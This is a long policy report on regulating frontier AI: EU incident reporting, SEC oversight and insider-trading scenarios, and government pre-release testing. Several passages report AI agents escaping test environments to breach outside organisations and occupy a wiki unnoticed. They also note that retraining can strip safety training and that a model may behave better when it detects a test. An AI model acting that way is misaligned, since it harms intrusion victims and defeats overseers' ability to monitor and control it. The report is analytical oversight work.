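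Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably covers the attack, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to Brussels. He calls voluntary disclosure by the companies a weak foundation for security. The Commission takes a broader view of its powers when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Its AI Office has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models broke into three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office had already found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer's own account can omit what a regulator wants to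 know.

Official knowledge remained patchy after the Commission gained its powers. OpenAI's agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed until outside researchers found them. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew what had happened in the "RubyGems" incident but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

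### Harms that occurred and harms that people feared

The attackers who breached Hugging Face obtained credentials and limited private data, and the company had to replace passwords and keys, hire forensic specialists and strengthen its systems. The three organisations that Anthropic's models entered were also victims. But the direct cause in each case was a developer's failure to contain its own models, and nobody has shown that an earlier test by a public body would have prevented these failures.

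The wiki incident is harder to classify, but it is better evidence of poor monitoring than of damage. Agents behaved in unintended ways for two months, yet The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

Most of the harms associated with Mythos Preview were fears, such as officials' fear of attacks on banks. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* reports critics' concern that giving the model to a small group of American companies left everyone else exposed. Organisations outside the group did lose time in which they could have searched their own systems for flaws. That was a real harm, but it came from not being able to use the model, and a regulator's test would not have repaired their software.

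The lack of a confirmed disaster is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic's restricted release kept the model away from most attackers as well as most regulators, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if criminals obtained a similar model before officials understood it. Harm from poor preparation is also hard to observe. If a bank takes three weeks too long to repair a flaw and nobody attacks, no list of incidents will include the risk it ran.

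### Whether rules on outcomes would be enough

Regulators could also regulate results rather than the models themselves. A supervisor could require banks to withstand attacks, report breaches and compensate customers, whatever tools the attackers used. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, already requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that these deadlines apply whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

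The approach does not become obsolete when a new model appears, and it does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing which models were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). For ordinary breaches, good security and prompt reporting may well do more than a regulator's own test of the model.

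But a victim's report arrives after the attack and may not identify its source. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. Until then, a regulator with only the victim's report would not have known which developer to call. Waiting for reports is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters, because the first report may describe an irreversible loss.

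Rules on outcomes still need a standard of reasonable security, which depends on what attackers can do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can produce working exploits for flaws that are public but that many organisations have not yet repaired. If a supervisor gives banks 30 days to install an important security update, it needs to know whether a criminal with a similar model could attack on the second day.

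## Whether the SEC can keep pace

A hedge fund with early access to a frontier model might notice a company's troubles before anyone else, or learn that an upcoming release will hurt other companies' shares. The SEC has to judge whether the fund may trade on what it knows. No public record shows that the SEC has tested a Mythos model, but the agency has strong powers over the fund and can track almost every U.S. stock trade.

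### What the SEC can see and compel

Public companies must disclose what SEC rules require and must not mislead investors. Much of this depends on whether a fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A bank that relies heavily on one AI supplier may have to say so in its annual report. But the bank is the first to judge what is material, and it can describe its use of AI in very general terms.

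Examiners can ask for much more. They could ask an investment adviser which models it uses, who checks the models' answers and what it promised the developer in return for early access. Investment advisers manage other people's money, and they include most large hedge fund managers. The SEC's Division of Examinations covers more than 34,000 firms and other bodies, according to *SEC Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). Both advisers and brokers are among them. For brokers, the SEC also relies on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body it supervises. FINRA oversees about 3,184 brokerage firms, according to Almazora's *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026).

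The SEC's budget request projects examinations of about 11% of advisers a year, down from 15%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source. At that rate the average adviser would wait nine years for an examination, but the SEC chooses firms by risk, so a large fund trading on AI could expect one sooner.

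The SEC has no general power over AI developers, so it cannot inspect Anthropic's safety tests or demand a model before release. Its disclosure rules do cover developers that belong to public companies, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind, and its antifraud rules bar private developers from lying to investors. In a formal investigation, the SEC can also subpoena anyone with relevant evidence, so it could make a developer hand over a list of the customers who had access to a model on a given day. But it needs a reason to open the investigation, and a subpoena for records does not give it a model to test.

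### The flash crash and the audit trail

The SEC's broadest source of trading data is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in American stocks and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report each day's activity by the next morning, and an investigator can follow an order from a customer's account through every firm that handled it. The database doesn't record why the customer traded, so a purchase based on a stolen secret looks the same as one based on a model's reading of an annual report.

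The SEC ordered the database after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because they had to piece together records from many separate markets. They concluded that one fund's automated sale of stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, had set off the fall. US authorities took until 2015 to charge Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

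Building the audit trail took even longer. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and left the design, the construction and much of the cost to the exchanges and FINRA. It approved their plan in November 2016. They replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting stock trades in June 2020, ten years after the crash. If the SEC set up an equally ambitious system for reporting the use of AI, several generations of models could be released and replaced before the system worked.

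The crash also gives some reason for optimism. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash and well before anyone could explain it, the SEC approved "circuit breakers" that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. It could act quickly because a pause would help regardless of what had caused the move. Investigators of a similar crash today would also have most of the stock and options records by the next morning, though they would still have to get the futures records elsewhere.

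Such a large collection of records is an attractive target for thieves. Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, wrote to Treasury Secretary Bessent that a model of this kind would need only one way into the CAT to expose the trading history of every retail investor in the country. In its letter, *Immediate Action Required* (2026), the group pointed out that 25 self-regulatory organisations own the database and that thousands of their employees and contractors can use it. It asked for an independent security audit, the destruction of investors' personal details and an end to the customer codes that link an investor's accounts.

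The association has opposed the CAT's collection of personal data from the start. It has published warnings since at least 2019, and in July 2025 it won a court ruling against the CAT's funding plan. It did not identify a specific flaw in the CAT that Mythos could exploit. Its description of the data was partly out of date, because in February 2025 the SEC had stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers.

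Still, a thief could do a lot of damage without any names, for example by working out a large fund's strategy and trading ahead of it, so the request for an audit is reasonable whatever the association's motives. The auditors could use a model like Mythos to look for flaws, and a licence for defensive security work would be enough. Ending the customer codes would hamper the SEC far more than an audit would. An investor who spread suspicious trades over forty brokers would look like forty unrelated customers, and investigators would have to ask each broker who was behind its account.

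### Staff losses in 2025

The SEC needs staff to examine firms and interpret trading records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the employees who left the SEC in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. The figures below come from its report, *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026).

| Division or office | Staff in October 2024 | Departures in fiscal 2025 | Share |
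|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Management | 219 | 53 | 24% |
| Trading and Markets | 276 | 60 | 22% |
| Enforcement | 1,305 | 235 | 18% |
| Information Technology | 209 | 34 | 16% |
| Examinations | 1,079 | 150 | 14% |
| Corporation Finance | 429 | 58 | 14% |
| Economic and Risk Analysis | 191 | 23 | 12% |
| Whole agency | 4,907 | 871 | 18% |

Losses on this scale are very unusual for the SEC. From 2013 to 2021, 3% to 5% of staff in its most important divisions left each year, although that count was made slightly differently. Most of those who left in 2025 accepted the administration's incentives to go, and the SEC dismissed nobody in response to the president's orders. By January 2026 it had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014.

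Staff losses were heaviest in the two divisions that write most of the rules for funds and markets. Investment Management told the SEC's personnel officials that it had lost expertise in rulemaking and in the Investment Company Act of 1940, the main law on mutual funds. Employees with at least 20 years at the agency were especially likely to take the buyouts. The Division of Economic and Risk Analysis, where many of the SEC's data specialists work, lost the smallest share of its staff in the table.

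GAO also interviewed 61 employees in May and June 2025, chosen at random from supervisors and other staff in each division. Forty-eight described problems caused by the departures, and 33 said the people who left had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. Thirteen did not expect to meet their goals for the year, were unsure whether they could, or said managers had already lowered those goals. One supervisor's team had its target for reviewing company disclosures cut by 20%.

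GAO chose the interviewees at random, which makes the interviews better evidence than volunteers' complaints would be. But the sample was small, GAO had to find replacements when too few people in some groups responded, and it warns that the results do not represent the whole agency. The interviews also took place only weeks after most of the departures, when disruption was probably near its worst, though eight people thought the full effects were still to come. GAO asked about personnel management, so the answers show little about whether the SEC has people who understand frontier models.

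The SEC has begun to plan for new hires. It froze hiring to save money at the start of fiscal 2024, before the government-wide freeze of January 2025. By July 2025 it had asked for exemptions for 18 positions, nine of them two-year fellowships for accountants. In December it submitted a staffing plan listing positions each division might fill, and a new hiring committee began collecting information on the most urgent needs. GAO gives no total for the planned hires. Officials had already noticed that few employees knew both rulemaking and cryptocurrency, and people who know both rulemaking and frontier AI are probably at least as hard to find.

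### The SEC's policy on AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). When the SEC writes "super intelligence", it means what most people call AI, including ordinary software, whereas developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). In December some agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

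Much of the SEC's policy on AI concerns the agency's own use of it. The SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025 to coordinate projects across the agency, remove obstacles and maintain internal rules, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence at the SEC* (updated 2026). The page also lists Valerie Szczepanik as chief AI officer and links to an inventory of the SEC's AI uses. None of the listed duties involves testing the models that brokers and funds use.

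The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks existing principles are sufficient for the firms the agency regulates. In a March speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), he argued that companies should disclose AI developments under the same materiality standard as anything else. He said special disclosure items for every new technology would bury investors in detail. By May he had added, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, and that firms remain responsible for the results. He also warned that if many firms adopt the same tools, errors could spread "at an alarming speed".

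In a preliminary proposal in December 2025, the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee said the SEC should make companies define what they mean by AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. The committee said investors struggle to compare companies' AI risks. Atkins rejected the idea the same day because companies already have to report anything material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

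Atkins is probably right that a compulsory section on AI would produce a lot of empty text. But materiality is a poor test for the danger he described in May. Suppose 300 companies rely on the same model for minor decisions. Each can correctly conclude that its own use is immaterial and leave it out, so the SEC cannot learn from their filings that one fault would affect all 300. The SEC would learn more about this shared reliance by asking the firms it examines a few standard questions than by requiring long public disclosures.

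The SEC could put such questions to firms under its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which list super intelligence among emerging technologies. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, as cited by Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, last year's priorities stressed what firms claimed about their use of AI, while this year's put more weight on how firms defend themselves against AI-enabled threats. Examiners will check whether firms are ready for faked voices and video, such as a voicemail in which the chief executive appears to authorise an urgent payment.

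On November 9, the SEC held a public roundtable on super intelligence and machine-readable data. One panel was to discuss how market participants use the technology, and the other its risks and costs and what the SEC should consider to make it easier to use (Alois, 2026, *SEC And AI*). Atkins stressed that the technology depends on the quality of the data it receives (Bulusu, 2026, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*). A roundtable is an easy way to learn what firms are doing, but firms are unlikely to describe a profitable advantage in front of competitors.

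### A fund with a ten-week lead

Suppose a hedge fund gets a frontier model ten weeks before its competitors and, unlike Anthropic's first Mythos partners, is allowed to use it for investment research. US insider trading law determines whether the fund may trade on what it learns, and that law does not entitle every investor to the same information.

Courts developed most of insider trading law from a general ban on fraud in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Broadly, a trader breaks it by trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting, because he owed no duty to the shareholders who sold to him. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), it held that a lawyer who traded on the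 plans of his firm's client had defrauded the firm and the client, even though he bought shares in a different company, the takeover target. Someone who trades on a secret about an AI model can therefore commit insider trading even if the shares are in a company that had nothing to do with the model.

In the simplest version, the fund uses the model to analyze company filings, satellite photographs and shipping records that anyone could obtain. The fund concludes that a retailer is in trouble and bets against its shares. This is legal because the fund broke no duty to reach its conclusion, even though that conclusion may be valuable and known only to the fund. Other investors lose some money to a better-equipped rival, as they do when a fund hires better analysts, and the share price reflects the retailer's problems sooner.

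The SEC would see a well-timed bet in the CAT and might suspect a tip from inside the retailer. If the fund credited the model's analysis of public documents, investigators could give the same model those documents and see whether it reached the same conclusion. A match would be decent evidence but not proof, because the fund might have received a tip and used the model to produce an innocent explanation. The investigators would need the version that the fund used, without internet access, since a newer model's training data may include what later happened to the retailer. The SEC would therefore benefit more from continued access to the model a year later, when the developer might have withdrawn it, than from early access.

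The law is less clear if the fund uses the model to find security flaws. In a similar episode in 2016, the security company MedSec took flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings. A fund that finds a flaw in a product it has lawfully bought generally owes the manufacturer no duty of confidence. Breaking into the manufacturer's network to read its unpublished results would be a crime, but it might not be securities fraud. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a federal appeals court said that lying about one's identity to gain access is deceptive, but doubted whether exploiting a weakness in computer code is deceptive or merely theft. Testing the model's hacking ability could help investigators judge whether the fund could have broken in, though a testing institute could run that test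 for them.

Suppose the fund makes money from the news of the model itself. It learns through its early-access agreement that the developer will release a cheap and very capable security product in ten weeks, and it bets against the shares of existing security companies. To decide whether such news is material, courts consider both the probability of the event and its likely effect. A 60% chance of a release that would cut a share price by 15% implies an expected fall of 9%, which most investors would want to know about. If the fund promised to keep the news secret, trading on it is probably illegal.

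The fund's lawyers would closely examine the wording of that promise. Under an SEC rule, an agreement to keep information confidential is enough to create a duty. But in 2009 a federal judge in Texas held, in the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, that the agreement must also include a promise not to use the information. An appeals court revived the case without settling the point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. Developers could remove much of the doubt by adding a ban on trading to their early-access agreements.

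The SEC would see the bets in the CAT and could compare them with the date of the release. It would not know that the fund had early access, since developers publish only some of the names of early users. Once suspicious, the SEC could obtain the rest by subpoena. Testing the model would add very little, because the SEC could judge how important the news was from the movement in share prices after the release. A list of early users and the dates they got access would be far more useful, and much easier to provide.

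Examiners could also act before anyone trades. A registered adviser must have written policies to prevent the misuse of non-public information, and the SEC can penalise it for poor policies without proving that anyone traded illegally. An examiner could ask whether the adviser restricts trading in companies that an upcoming model is likely to affect.

The developer might instead trade for itself, using its knowledge of its own release date to bet against the security companies through an ordinary brokerage account. This is often legal, because the developer deceives nobody by using its own secret and owes no duty to the security companies' shareholders. The fund would not be deceiving the developer either if it had the developer's permission to trade. An employee who secretly made the same bet, however, would be stealing the developer's information.

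The developer's legal position would be much weaker if it traded on its customers' secrets. If a public company let the developer search its software under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer found a disastrous flaw, betting against the company before the flaw was fixed could well be fraud. The same applies to trading on plans that customers typed into the model, if the developer had promised to keep them private. The SEC would see the developer's trades in the Consolidated Audit Trail but would have no routine right to examine the developer unless it was also, say, a registered adviser. Investigators would need the developer's trading records, release plans and customer agreements, and would learn almost nothing from the model itself.

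In a final version of the scenario, the ten weeks are over and a hundred funds use the same model. The funds do not consult each other or hold any non-public information, but the model gives them similar advice and they all sell at once. The law on non-public information permits this. The selling threatens the market's stability rather than its fairness, and even slight similarity between the funds' decisions increases that danger sharply.

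Suppose each of *n* funds buys or sells $10 million of shares with equal probability, and the correlation between any two funds' decisions is *ρ*. The standard deviation of their combined order, which measures how large the imbalance between buying and selling typically is, equals

$10 million × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

For 100 funds that decide independently, this comes to $100 million. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is $330 million, and if all the funds follow the model exactly it is $1 billion.

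Testing the model would help here. The SEC's economists could give it the same bad news many times, with different instructions and portfolios, and measure how often it recommended selling. They could see a wave of selling in the CAT only after it had started, and could not tell whether a shared model had caused it. Few of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected any data on this kind of risk. The test would not fully predict how funds trade, since they add private data and their own rules, and some might deliberately trade against the crowd. But the SEC could run the test with an ordinary subscription bought on the day of general release, before most funds had built the model into their trading, so it would not need early access or a version without safeguards.

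### How far the SEC is behind

People who say the SEC cannot keep pace usually start by pointing out that it learns about new models late. This part of their argument is strong, because even a private briefing in April would not have given SEC staff the weeks of practice with Mythos Preview that staff at the large banks were getting.

Learning about a model late does harm only if the SEC needs that knowledge to do its work. Atkins's reply, that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", is a good one. In the cases of the fund and the developer, legality depended mostly on who owed a duty to whom, which investigators could establish from contracts, messages and trades. The SEC has prosecuted insider trading for decades without testing traders' telephones and spreadsheets.

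The reply fails where nobody has done anything wrong, for example when a hundred funds sell on the same advice. It is also weak on security, because the SEC needs to know what attackers' tools can do, both to judge whether a broker's defences are reasonable and to protect its own data. A testing institute can provide much of this knowledge, but someone at the SEC still has to understand the results and work out what they mean for a broker.

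The SEC has lost staff, but the effect on its ability to oversee AI is harder to establish. The number of enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money the SEC obtained in them fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Some of the decline may be deliberate rather than a result of lost capacity, because the SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by numbers of cases or dollars, and they have changed which cases they want staff to bring. The totals also include many cases that have nothing to do with AI.

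AI tools could make up for some of the staff losses. The Examinations division has lost 14% of its staff, so those who remain would need to become 16% more productive to do the same amount of work (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). Trading and Markets would need a 28% gain. Gains of this size are plausible for work such as reading filings and choosing which firms to examine, two uses that Atkins described in March. Hunter cites the law firm Proskauer's view that examiners with these tools "may simply find more", even if their priorities stay the same.

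However, flagging more suspicious accounts creates more work for staff. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trading accounts belong to people misusing secret information. A tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent accounts produces 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Staff would have to investigate 1,089 accounts, more than nine in ten of them innocent. The SEC cannot skip these reviews, because Atkins insists that a person be involved at every stage and that an algorithm's finding not be the only basis for an enforcement action. A tool that caught as many misusers but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent accounts would produce about 100 false alarms, cutting the total to 190. The SEC therefore has a practical interest in using good models itself, whether or not it tests them as a regulator.

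The SEC also has to check the work that staff do with these tools. GAO's *Updating Assessments of Staff Procedures Could Improve Key Agency Operations* (2026) found that the Division of Enforcement had not always used specific, measurable standards to test its own supervision, and that Corporation Finance had no documented way for supervisors to check how staff reviewed filings. The SEC had carried out three of GAO's six recommendations by summer 2026, including those on both problems. If the SEC had added AI to the old procedures, supervisors might have struggled to tell whether faster reviews were also worse.

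AI tools are much less likely to replace the rulemaking experts the SEC has lost. A model can summarise the Investment Company Act in seconds, but the SEC still needs people who know which draft rule will survive a lawsuit and which data a broker can realistically supply. Firms have AI too, and if they use it to produce more filings, more complex products and longer objections to proposed rules, the SEC would need some of its productivity gains just to handle the extra work.

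Slow rulemaking is a serious weakness when the SEC needs a new system, as the ten years between the flash crash and the first CAT reports suggest. It matters less for existing rules that apply whatever tool a firm uses. The ban on fraud needed no amendment for Mythos, and an examiner can ask about early access at the next inspection without a new rule. The SEC can therefore probably keep pace with fraud by the firms it oversees if it has enough investigators. It is much less prepared for a market in which many firms depend on the same few models, because the records it already collects do not show which models firms use.

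## Government testing by voluntary agreement

The SEC would probably have to ask a testing institute what a new model could do to a broker's defences. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the legal power to demand access to a model, so they can test one before release only if its developer agrees.

### A government test step by step

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the parties had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action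 Plan. CAISI can now do joint research with these companies and test their models before and after release. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating.

The developer then supplies a version of the model, which could be the one customers will get, an earlier snapshot, or the same model without safeguards. Testers can use the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do at its most dangerous, and the public version to measure how well the safeguards work. If the developer keeps training the model after handing it over, the results describe a different model from the one customers will get.

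Testers may have little time, because the 30 days of early access in the June executive order are a maximum. A developer that allowed three days would still be within the order's framework. The order does give the government access before early users, which would have spared CISA its nine-week wait for Mythos Preview.

Thirty days is enough for standard tests. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released it, though they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. CAISI's report on an earlier Moonshot model came out 36 days after that model's release. A test that needs a purpose-built replica of a payment system could easily take longer than 30 days.

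The developer usually gets the results and decides what to fix. Under the June order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives nobody a right to see them, and the public may see nothing. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Kimi K3 report appeared six weeks later, so either the halt had ended or it did not cover Chinese models.

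The developer decides whether to release the model. Neither institute can stop a release, though other parts of the US government have found ways to do so.

### Depth of access

What a test can establish depends on how much access testers have to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main forms of access.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can establish |
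|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | That an ability or flaw exists, if they find an input that reveals it |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, with a more efficient search |
| White-box | See all the model's internal workings and retrain it | Flaws that queries would probably miss, and abilities that training has suppressed |
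| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Where a problem came from and how the developer dealt with it |

Black-box testers can never rule out a flaw, but they can estimate how common it might be. If they send *n* random prompts and see no failure, the highest failure rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which makes *p* roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 good answers, the testers can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts. A service that handles 100 million daily prompts could still produce almost 100,000 failures a day. Attackers also choose their prompts carefully, so the failure rate they meet could be far higher.

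White-box testers can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the model's answer, then keep making the changes that push it towards a forbidden one. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would rarely think of. Testers can also briefly retrain the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. If testers can restore a dangerous ability that easily, so could a thief with a stolen copy of the model.

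Examining a model's internal workings can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model is very unlikely to treat them differently. The researchers accept that these methods are imperfect and hard to apply to large models.

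The developer's documents save testers time. Retraining a model requires code and settings that can take weeks or months to get right, so testers with a 30-day limit would do much better to use the developer's. They can also read the developer's test results and concentrate on what it left out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any model design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage holds only if the testers have the version that customers use. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who had removed them.

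Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading models had received little more than black-box access and some documentation. Government testers now get more. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic has given government researchers data from its safety filters. This addresses one of the paper's complaints, that black-box testers cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it. But NIST's announcement does not mention model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), retraining or training records, so CAISI may still lack the deepest access.

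The access testers need depends on what they want to know. A break-in either works or fails, so testers who only send prompts to an unfiltered model can learn a lot about its hacking ability. They would need to retrain the model to find out what someone who stole it could make it do. They would need access to its internal workings to look for a hidden tendency to deceive, since a model might behave better when it detects a test. A public report should therefore state what access the testers had, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

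Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe one remedy, "de facto" white-box access, in which testers run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. A tester could still reconstruct the model from some combinations of results, a problem nobody had fully solved in 2024. Testers could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Other industries already give outsiders sensitive access. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential records under strict rules. Some risk of leaks would remain, but a developer's own employees pose a similar risk, especially when competitors try to hire them.

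### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI's most detailed recent public reports cover Chinese models that anyone could use, so CAISI did not need an agreement to test them.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) shows that an independent tester can reach a different result from the developer's own. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model scored 90% on a well-known science test, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% against Opus's 60% on a private programming test, and about 32% against 46% on hacking challenges.

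CAISI combined the tests with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates every *θ* and *δ* from the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

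The US government has an interest in showing that Chinese models are behind, and outsiders cannot repeat a private test. CAISI took the sensible precautions of choosing its tests before seeing the results and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Keeping tests private also prevents developers from training their models on the questions.

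The Kimi K3 report is more useful to a bank supervisor. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 took over the whole of The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never took full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to make it available for anyone to download four days after the report came out. A bank could soon face attackers with a copy that no developer could switch off.

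American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. The Kimi K3 report averages the results of the best ones, so a supervisor could learn roughly what they can do without their safeguards, but not which model a particular bank should worry about.

### From the June order to the unpublished framework

In spring 2026, the US administration considered going well beyond voluntary agreements. According to Just Security, Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to a reported plan to give the NSA and the national cyber director's office first access to new models, arguing that it would effectively make releases subject to government approval.

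The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it hours beforehand. According to Tillipman, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly objected by phone. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

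On June 12, the Commerce Department acted through export controls, which normally restrict who may receive sensitive technology, so it needed neither the June order nor Anthropic's consent. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check customers' nationality. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

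At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had shared the names of the first partners with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, he said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

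The administration completed the voluntary framework on August 1. It showed the document to selected technology companies but generally excluded smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

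### Whether the arrangement amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to act and faces a penalty for acting without it. The Center for American Progress argues that frontier developers are now in this position in practice. The government showed on June 12 that it could take a model off the market. OpenAI then accepted a request it plainly disliked and waited for approval before a full launch. Any other developer would have to assume that refusing could bring export controls.

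Adam Conner, who wrote that critique, points out in October's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. His view has support from outside his political camp in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which describes the June order as the start of a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites both Fable and GPT-5.6.

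The government says developers take part voluntarily, and the wording of the order supports this. CSIS called the order light-touch and saw it as a sign of little appetite for regulating the industry. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and expects the courts would quickly block any attempt. This is a good argument about the order, but it does not cover the Commerce Department's June 12 action, which relied on a separate export law.

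Of the two episodes in June, GPT-5.6 is much better evidence for the licensing argument, because OpenAI delayed the launch at the government's request and went ahead once it had approval. The government removed Fable 5 after its release, which is closer to a product recall. GPT-5.6 is still only one launch, and OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the government's goodwill. A developer could settle whether the system is voluntary by declining a request and releasing its model on the planned day. If it faced no consequences, the system would be voluntary. No developer is publicly known to have tried this since June 12.

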